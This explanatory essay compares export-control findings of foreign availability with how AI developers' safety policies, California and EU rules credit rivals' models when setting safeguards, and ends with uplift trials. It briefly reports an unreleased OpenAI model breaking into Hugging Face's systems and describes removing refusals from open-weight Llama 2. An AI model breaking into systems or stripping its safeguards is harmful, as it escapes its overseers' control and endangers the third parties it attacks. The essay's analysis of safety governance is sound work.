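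GAO also discussed rating a computer by the highest performance its owner could get from it. Under the existing rules, a company could ship a machine with one processor and three empty slots, and the government would rate it as a one-processor machine even though the buyer could then add three uncontrolled processors. Assessors of AI models face the same choice when they decide how much elicitation to do, because users can fine-tune an open-weight model or give it tools after its release.

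The President's August 2000 report also contained little about consequences. A second Stanford study, from 1998, had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the President's report included 22 of them and no assessment of how any would affect national security. The administration had reported that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such applications, but the Stanford researchers had written that they lacked the information to judge which countries could use the computers for which applications.

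### The forecast of 2002

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, asked the government to raise the limit again. Industry representatives told Defense officials that 32-processor servers built around Intel's new Itanium chip would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. They called China the important long-term market and warned that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same. On 28 December the administration passed the forecast on to Congress and named ten companies as producers. In January 2002 President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, about the power of one such server.

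GAO contacted all ten companies. As of May 2002, only one, Unisys, was making the machine. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make it, citing a lack of software and customers for such powerful servers. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002. Unisys is an American company, so the only machine in production did not come from a foreign source. Unisys's director of government affairs was one of the coalition's two co-chairs.

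Commerce could have opened a formal foreign availability assessment but did not. Officials told GAO this was because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. Commerce had held meetings and looked at manufacturers' websites, but the material it collected did not show that the ten companies planned to make 32-processor servers. GAO learned what the companies planned mainly by asking them. Commerce also said it had completed a worldwide market analysis, but it did not produce one when GAO asked for documentation.

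There was little sign that the old limit was costing American companies much business. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

Foreign competitors also faced stricter rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that replaced CoCom in 1996 and agrees on which goods to control, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that the American increase gave American exporters an advantage. Commerce objected that the United States had formally kept the 28,000 limit and only granted an exception up to 190,000, and that most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. GAO answered that an exporter who no longer needs a licence gets the same benefit either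 way, and that some members' rules had no such exceptions.

The executive branch did not think the failed forecast undermined its decision. Commerce conceded that the market had grown more slowly than expected, but argued that controls had to reflect the computing power people could assemble from mass-produced processors. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps, but maintained that high-performance computers "can no longer be controlled effectively". It argued that clusters could do the work of controlled machines in the vast majority of applications, and that some restricted countries might be among the best at building them. Commerce also cited GAO's own 2000 finding that controls on single machines were ineffective.

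GAO answered that clusters were still slower and took more effort to use than single machines, and that raising the limit let users avoid these drawbacks. It cited an October 2001 Defense Department study, which concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of single American machines and should not be used to justify decontrolling all high-performance computers. Two offices in the department thought that countries of concern could already build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and the department's technology security agency thought that those countries still faced significant obstacles.

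The State Department may have been right, since the government might have been unable to keep the same computing power out of China even though nine companies had not built a server. But the department was defending the decision with a different claim from the one Congress had received. Congress had received a forecast about a product that buyers could order, which GAO could check by contacting ten companies. The State Department's claim was about clusters that skilled users could build themselves, and checking it required evidence on how well clusters performed military calculations. The administration had that evidence, with experts on both sides, but did not present it to Congress.

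GAO found the President's next justification, in February 2006, incomplete as well. It had suggested that Congress enforce the reporting law, and it closed that suggestion as "not implemented". The limit rose again in 2016 under a newer measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

### Plasma etching equipment, 2014 to 2023

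Commerce was less receptive to makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. GAO noted in 2002 that Commerce had not accepted their argument that their products were available abroad, though they had offered proof that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations. In July 2014 a trade association for the industry, Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI), filed a formal claim about *anisotropic plasma dry etching equipment*. These machines use an electrically charged gas to cut patterns into the wafers used to make chips. Anisotropic etching cuts mainly in one direction, producing narrow trenches with straight walls.

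The control covered machines that were designed for features of 65 nanometres or less and etched evenly across the whole wafer. Factories used them to make chips for phones and computers, as well as for radars and military communications. SEMI claimed that Chinese companies already made comparable machines in sufficient quantity.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened an assessment on 8 September and gave the public 15 days to comment. In its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), BIS asked for the names of Chinese models and manufacturers, production and sales figures, and any tests of Chinese machines. It also asked what the control was costing American companies, which is useful to know but is not evidence of availability.

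BIS officials then visited a Chinese company that made etching machines within the controlled range and a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips for other companies, that was using a Chinese machine. Commerce had made no such visits for the Itanium servers. In February, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the equipment met all four criteria. The process took about seven months from SEMI's claim and five from the formal start, compared with the average of 16 months that GAO had found in the 1980s.

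SEMI had as much interest in the outcome as the computer coalition, but its claim was about existing machines that officials could inspect. A working machine in a customer's factory is good evidence that a Chinese buyer can get it and that it does its job, but weaker evidence that enough of them are available. The published notice gives no production figures to support its claim that there was enough Chinese equipment to make the control ineffective, so an outsider cannot check that part of the finding.

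The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) first relaxed the control soon afterwards, in a rule that took effect on 21 May 2015. The rule made the machines eligible for License Exception CIV, which let exporters ship certain goods to civilian buyers in countries such as China without individual licences. Removing the control entirely required the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, and BIS had drafted a proposal for the State Department to submit.

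The exception also covered software and technology for developing and producing the machines, although BIS had asked the public for evidence only about equipment. A foundry that can buy a Chinese etching machine gains little from access to an American one, but a Chinese toolmaker might gain much more from American production technology if it could use that technology to improve on its current machines. BIS stated that equivalent items were available in China, but neither notice describes comparing Chinese and American production know-how. An AI assessor should likewise not assume that a method for training a model is available because a comparable model is.

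BIS abolished License Exception CIV for all goods in 2020. By then the exception no longer mattered for the etching machines of 2014, because the government had removed the control on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dates that change to 2015 and attributes it to the machines' availability from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

In October 2022 BIS imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Some covered listed machines and others covered uses, such as the production of advanced chips. A year later BIS put etching machines back on the control list. The new entries cover more precise equipment, including machines that etch sideways as well as downwards, which the newest three-dimensional transistors require. BIS stated that, with limited exceptions, the equipment in the 2023 rule is used only to make logic chips of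 the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or chips with those newer transistor shapes. Exporters need a licence to send it to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and few licence exceptions apply.

The 2015 finding by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concerned machines that could etch features of 65 nanometres, and the new control applied to more precise machines, so BIS had not reversed its finding. BIS gave a similar history for deposition equipment, which adds thin layers of material to a wafer. It had decontrolled older machines because of technological advances and foreign availability, and in 2023 it reused their vacated entry on the control list for newer ones. An availability finding for an AI model should likewise name the level of capability it covers, so that nobody can cite it later for a stronger model.

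BIS justified the new etching controls partly by stating that machines this precise were "only available from Wassenaar Arrangement Participating States". But the members had not yet agreed to control these machines, so one made in another member country could still reach China unless that country restricted it too. Companies had complained that foreign products outside American control would undercut the rule. BIS answered that the matter was too urgent to wait for an agreement and invited comments on any changes in foreign availability.

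Companies persuaded BIS to narrow some controls. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 wording for tungsten deposition covered a type of equipment that factories had used for more than two decades to make much older chips. BIS rewrote the entry to describe the advanced process more precisely. The commenter had an interest in a narrower control, but BIS could verify the technical fact it offered.

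These rules don't show whether machines or technology sold after 2015 helped Chinese companies reach the more advanced processes that BIS later restricted. Finding out would require tracing what exporters sold and how the buyers used it.

### What a later control can still reach

A government's control over exported machines depends on how much support buyers need after delivery, and owners of chip-making machines need a lot. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2023 that exporters typically keep staff on site to help operate the equipment. Its rules also restrict Americans from servicing machines for advanced Chinese chip factories, so they can affect equipment already installed. A factory can keep using a machine after the supplier's engineers leave, but it must then find spare parts and expertise elsewhere.

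The government had less control over exported computers. Its inspectors could check that a machine was still where the exporter had sent it, but scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what it was calculating. Even the location checks depended on the host government. GAO reported that by 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding in China, whose government controlled the schedule. The risk from an exported computer fell a little as it wore out and newer machines surpassed it, but a machine that could help with a weapons calculation in 1998 could still do the same calculation in 2002.

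A downloaded AI model does not wear out, and its owner needs no spare parts or engineers from the developer. It needs computing hardware, but the owner can move it to a newer machine or copy it for someone else at almost no cost. The developer cannot recall these copies, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off a user at once.

This makes a mistaken finding of availability more serious for an open-weight model than for a machine. When the Itanium forecast failed in 2002, only one company was making the servers, so exporters had few to sell and the government still had time to change the limit. A developer that publishes weights because it wrongly expects rivals to match them soon doesn't have that time, since anyone who wants a copy can get one before the mistake becomes apparent.

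## How AI company policies and laws credit availability

No US agency rules on whether an AI capability is already available, the way BIS does for machines. Developers decide for themselves, under safety policies that they write and can change. Most of these policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Evidence of availability can affect whether a model crosses a threshold, how strong its safeguards must be, or whether the developer goes ahead despite the remaining risk. This evidence matters most in deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, because a model that never does may get no further scrutiny.

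### OpenAI's fixed baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in the biological and chemical area if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT, so the baseline includes search engines and textbooks but no modern chatbot. The availability of a rival's open-weight model therefore can't keep an OpenAI model below the threshold. In the earlier attacker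 example, OpenAI would count the whole rise from 1% to 5%, whatever the older open-weight model could do.

OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it is *net new*, meaning that the same attackers could not cause the harm at the same scale and cost using existing tools without frontier AI. The framework's example of existing tools is those available in 2021. Because the test includes attackers and cost, a model that lets a student make a weapon for $1,000 creates a net new danger even if a government laboratory can already make it for $10 million.

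Other thresholds are less firmly tied to a date. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework doesn't specify a date for "existing." If a rival's model removed a bottleneck last month, an assessor could argue that the next model has nothing left to remove. The self-improvement thresholds avoid this problem by referring to OpenAI's own research in 2024.

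### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Rivals' models enter when OpenAI chooses safeguards. The framework anticipates that another developer may develop or release a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. That would raise the risk in the world and limit how much of it OpenAI's own safeguards could remove. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

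- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The condition about overall risk has to be the main limit, because staying more protective than the rival is easy if the rival has published its weights. Users can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy and nobody monitors it, so almost any safeguard on a model that OpenAI hosts would be stricter.

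The clause also doesn't require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's. OpenAI could cite a rival model that had barely reached High to justify weaker safeguards on a much more capable model of its own, unless the judgement about overall risk prevented this. The export regulations are stricter, because a finding of foreign availability extends only to similar items that are no more capable. OpenAI's clause also covers a system that a rival has developed but kept to itself, even though attackers can't use it. It sets no date for restoring the safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

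OpenAI can also take rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards for each deployment that the framework covers. Among other things, the group must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this review. The group could accept a somewhat weaker safeguard partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI's only duty to tell the public would be the framework's general promise to explain major deployment decisions. But the review covers only other companies' models, so OpenAI can't cite its own last release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group.

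### The clause in late 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the 2021 baseline in the middle of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its sections on accepting risk and on safety mitigations have no equivalent of the clause about rivals. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or not deploy. OpenAI's risk assessments may still draw on "market analyses" and on lessons from other deployed models, so rivals' products could influence its estimate of the risk.

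An unreleased OpenAI model then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting it. Neither document mentions the clause about rivals.

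The April 2025 framework was still in use two weeks later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress. The clause therefore remained in effect at least until the Astra decision, and OpenAI had not said whether the revision would keep it.

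There is no sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause. Using it requires a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI made none in its August account, which describes stricter safeguards instead. The company had paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky workloads from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with other developers' before releasing them in 2025, but it did not need the clause because it had concluded that the models were below High.

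### Anthropic's move away from unconditional limits

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". As Williams and colleagues recount, the policy had in mind a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version was much more permissive, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic argued that the added risk would be small, and it committed to pressing for US regulation.

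Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a *collective action problem*, in which no party can get the good outcome by acting alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on without any, the least careful would set the pace. The careful one would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable regardless of what other companies do.

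The introduction says the old promise applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That overstates it, since the policy had contained an exception for rivals since October 2024. Anthropic previously owed the safeguards by default, unless it could point to a less careful rival. Under the rewritten policy, it commits to its own plans and treats a more ambitious set of standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

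Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its argument is a forecast about rivals, like the ones American officials used to loosen computer controls. The forecast may prove right, but Anthropic could also have prepared with an exception that applied only once the situation arose, keeping the stricter default until then.

The new policy still contains firm commitments. For AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what any other company does. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, checks on users exempt from those classifiers, and rewards for people who find ways around them. OpenAI's clause would let it lower its safeguards in this area,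 but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent.

The commitments become looser as models become more capable, and are loosest for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic lists several projects for these models, including logging all its critical development work and better security research, but says that it cannot guarantee on its own how safe they will be.

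### Which past the threshold refers to

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one of its weapons thresholds, the one for *novel* weapons. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work for which the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to Anthropic's policy explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, that baseline includes early chatbots such as GPT-4. The two companies also measure help to different people, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's even if both companies assessed it correctly.

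The threshold for AI research shows how difficult it can be to choose a baseline even when no rival is involved. Suppose AI tools make research much faster, but progress would otherwise have slowed, for example because better ideas were getting harder to find. The overall pace then stays the same as before, even though it would be much slower without the tools. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would *not* cross the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. That choice is defensible for this purpose but would be a poor one for weapons, where an attacker who succeeds only because of the model counts against it even if the total number of attacks hasn't risen.

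### What Anthropic must disclose when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. The first appeared in February 2026. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

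This is a valuable rule because a marginal figure on its own doesn't show whether the total is tolerable.

Four further analyses become compulsory when Anthropic finds that systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk:

1. **Competitors.** How the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of its competitors.
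2. **Use of the comparison.** How these comparisons affected the risk assessment.
3. **Benefits.** What good would come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy.
4. **Advocacy.** What it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Of all the requirements in these policies, the advocacy requirement is the closest to the President's national security override in export control, which obliges the government to negotiate with supplying countries. But an override keeps the licence requirement in place during the talks, while Anthropic can release its model and advocate regulation afterwards. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company may be unable to avoid those risks, but a government that could regulate all the companies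 could avoid them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it too. This brings in people who don't run the company day to day. The requirement also creates an incentive to describe the role of marginal risk as minor, and Anthropic gives no test for distinguishing a major role from a partial one.

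The extra analyses have a similar gap, because they apply only if Anthropic has first decided that the industry-wide risk is high. If it decides that the risk is moderate, it can still cite a rival's model without supplying the competitor comparison. Relying on marginal risk doesn't automatically trigger an external review either. Anthropic requires one only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for one. Yet a claim about competitors is one of the parts of a report that most needs an outside check, because the company can't see how its competitors' products work.

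### Who bears the burden of proof

An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes how its safety commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a model past the AI research threshold, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, again delaying if necessary. If even one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

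These commitments take effect only when the evidence is good. Anthropic warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. If it can't tell how close a secretive competitor is, it isn't clearly in the lead, so its commitment to delay doesn't bind it. OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, because the company must confirm that a dangerous rival system exists before it lowers its safeguards. Such defaults also mattered in the 1980s, when Commerce had little evidence about where the parts of foreign products came from.

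Anthropic says that it may also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This lets its executives be more careful than the policy requires, but it isn't a commitment that outsiders can hold them to.

### Google, Meta and other developers

By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, writing for the research institute GovAI, found that at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. xAI had a framework but was not among the six. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, these were:

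| Company and date of policy | What the policy compares | Where the comparison enters |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model's capabilities with those of publicly available models that have weaker security | Level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | What could happen with and without "this particular model" | Capability threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The model's help with that of other tools and information, including current open-weight models | Assessment of capability |
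| Amazon, February 2025 | The model's help with that of public research and existing tools, which might include other models | Assessment of capability |

Google DeepMind narrowed its position in 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept a provision about security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Considering availability is more defensible there, because a spy who can get equally capable weights from a less secure company gains little by stealing Google's. The argument still depends on the two models being equivalent, and it doesn't justify relaxing the safeguards against people who misuse the model through Google's own products.

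Meta's approach gives availability more weight than any other approach in the table. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not happen without it. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below the threshold, because neither would be unique. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

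Microsoft, and perhaps Amazon, also use a moving baseline, unlike OpenAI in its biological threshold.

### Can a company make the comparison?

To lower its safeguards without raising the total risk, a company must first show that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own will make no meaningful difference. Williams and colleagues argue that each step is difficult and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would carry them out.

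Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established whether the model needed them. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

One company's caution about its own model can make a competitor less cautious. Suppose a company announces that its new model *may* be able to help novices make a pathogen, and adds safeguards. A competitor that reads the announcement as proof of the capability now has a reason to relax its own safeguards. But "we cannot rule it out" only justifies protecting a model against misuse, and doesn't establish that the capability is available to anyone. A company that wants credit for availability should need positive evidence of it.

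Rivals' safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A developer may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and Williams and colleagues note that testing a model's answers may not reveal everything its developer has done. Different training methods can provide equal protection. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't rank a rival's. Much of this difficulty disappears with an open-weight model, because a competitor can download it and test it with the refusals removed.

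A company gives too much credit for availability when it overrates a rival's capabilities or underrates the rival's safeguards. The opposite mistakes leave the company with safeguards that cost it money, so it has a good reason to look for those mistakes. AI companies have no counterpart to the Defense Department, which disputed findings of availability in the 1980s.

### The case for taking competitors into account

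The companies' defence has some merit. If a safeguard makes the world no safer because attackers will simply use another model, a developer can reasonably ask why it should pay for it. Williams and colleagues accept this intuition and add a motive missing from the frameworks, which is that safeguards take time and money and can put a careful company at a disadvantage. They think this matters especially in what Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2024 about conditional safety commitments, called a "high-stakes, global technology race".

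One objection is that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early investment in safety can prepare a company for regulation. These benefits are real but uncertain, and they would not persuade a company that expected a six-month delay to make it lose the race. The more serious objection is that many small reductions in safety can add up, or that one careless release can lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

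Williams and colleagues also compare the practice with other industries. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. This analogy suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. Their comparison with virus research is closer. A laboratory that starts working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several others already have it, although those laboratories are all strictly regulated.

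A European transport principle is a better guide to which competitor an AI company should compare itself with. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the comparison is with good practice, and standards can rise as practice improves. OpenAI's clause instead compares its safeguards with those of a developer that has failed to match them. Anthropic comes closer to the transport principle by committing to copy a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar.

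Anthropic's collective-action argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that holding back would remove little risk because others would supply the same capability. This is a claim for availability credit, and testing rivals' models can support or refute it. The second is that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than behind it, through its research and its influence on policy. Such a benefit could justify releasing a model that adds a great deal of risk, but it would not reduce the added risk.

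An assessment should estimate added risk separately from the benefits that might justify it. If a company believes that its place at the frontier is worth a four-point increase in an attacker's chance of success, it should report all four points and defend the trade, rather than report an increase of one point. Anthropic's separate benefits analysis makes this possible, but only in reports that trigger the extra requirements. For other reports, the policy has a less detailed general requirement to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

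### What California counts as publicly available

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

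The law excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if that information is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A textbook or website can therefore count as the other source, but a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model cannot. New sources can count as they are published, including a laboratory manual that comes out next year.

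This prevents developers from using one another's models as an excuse, at least in deciding what the law covers. But the wording doesn't clearly settle how to treat information that comes from a model and is then published elsewhere. If a user posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, a developer could argue that the website is now the source, and a regulator could answer that the instructions still come from a foundation model. This question will become more important as more AI-written text appears on the web.

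The exclusion also covers only information. An assistant that diagnoses why a protocol failed provides help that a library copy of the protocol does not, and a model that carries out a cyberattack does something no document does. A developer would have to show that the public source offers the help in a substantially similar form. Even then, SB 53 mainly affects what a framework must address, and it sets no level of marginal risk below which a developer may release a model.

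### The European comparison with a safe model

Developers can choose to follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, for example by exempting it from independent external evaluation.

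Despite how it sounds, the phrase does not give credit for availability. A model can generally serve as the reference only if it went through the full risk process and its risks were found acceptable, or if it was on the market before the code appeared. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and what protects it, and is assumed to know this about its own models. It must then show that the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests and has no known differences expected to raise the risk.

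A developer therefore relies on an earlier finding of safety, so it can't point to a dangerous model and argue that another would make little difference. Requiring the developer to have inside knowledge of the reference model also answers much of GovAI's objection to judging competitors from public information. The exception for older models is the weak point, since age alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

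The code gives availability more weight when the risk is theft of a model. Its security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues read the code as permitting comparisons with open models for security, but found it less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for safety measures, such as those against misuse.

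### The withdrawn American rule on model weights

For a few months, American export controls seemed likely to apply directly to AI models. In January 2025 BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models to many destinations. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. No open-weight model was known to have used that many at the time.

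The BIS rule did not restrict weights that a developer had already published. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even if its training exceeded the computing limit. This baseline would have risen whenever a developer published a more powerful open-weight model. BIS chose this comparison over a fixed computing limit alone so that it would not restrict a closed model when buyers could download a better one.

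This was a much looser test than the one in the foreign availability regulations, which count only non-US sources. Under the AI rule, an American company's open-weight release could free its American competitors' closed models from control. The test didn't require a separate finding on quantity, which makes sense because one published copy can supply everyone. But comparing models by overall power could miss the particular ability that makes one dangerous. A closed model that is weaker overall might still be better at designing pathogens. The older regulations would have covered that difference because they compare attributes relevant to the purpose of the control.

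BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It therefore never became clear how officials would have identified the most powerful open-weight model, or how quickly they would have noticed when a more powerful one was released.

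## Controlled trials with human participants

Several company thresholds depend on how much a model helps a particular kind of person, such as a novice with basic training. An *uplift trial* measures this directly. Researchers recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

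### What the comparison group has

The volunteers without the model form the *comparison group*, and their tools are the trial's baseline. Suppose that people who use a new model score an average of 50 out of 100 at a planning task, whatever else they have. The measured uplift then depends on what the researchers give everyone else:

| Comparison group's tools | Its average score | Measured uplift |
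|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 45 points |
| Search engine | 20 | 30 points |
| Search engine and an older open-weight model | 45 | 5 points |

A control group without web access is of little use for estimating added risk, because a real attacker can at least search the web. A baseline of web search without AI tools stays fixed, but adding the best existing model makes the baseline change as better models are released. A developer could accurately report a gain of 30 points or 5 for the same model, depending on the baseline.

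The 5-point difference is also much harder to detect. If individual scores typically vary by 20 points around their group's average, a trial needs about 8 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real 30-point difference (a *statistical power* of 80%), and about 250 for the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. A small trial comparing a new model with an existing one is therefore likely to find no significant difference, whether or not there is one.

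### The early studies

In an influential early study in 2023, Gopal and colleagues tested whether open-weight models could help people obtain a pandemic virus. They asked hackathon participants to find out how to get one using two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and a copy trained to stop refusing. The original mostly refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information. The study showed that refusals were easy to remove, but it had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure how much the model added to what people could find on the web. Critics pointed out that the same participants might have found the information with a search engine.

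Two trials published in January 2024 had internet-only groups. In one, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly two times in three.

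OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, 50 biology experts and 50 students, who used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. It was not statistically significant after a *Bonferroni correction*, which requires stronger evidence for each result when a study makes many comparisons. The larger gain among experts is a reason for caution about later trials, because most of them recruited only novices.

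### Planning and computer tasks in 2025 and 2026

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned the acquisition of a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic reported the ratios without a significance test, according to Gupta and colleagues. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

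These ratios are relative increases, so they don't show the starting point. Neither does a larger figure from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. The finding comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of two years of testing.

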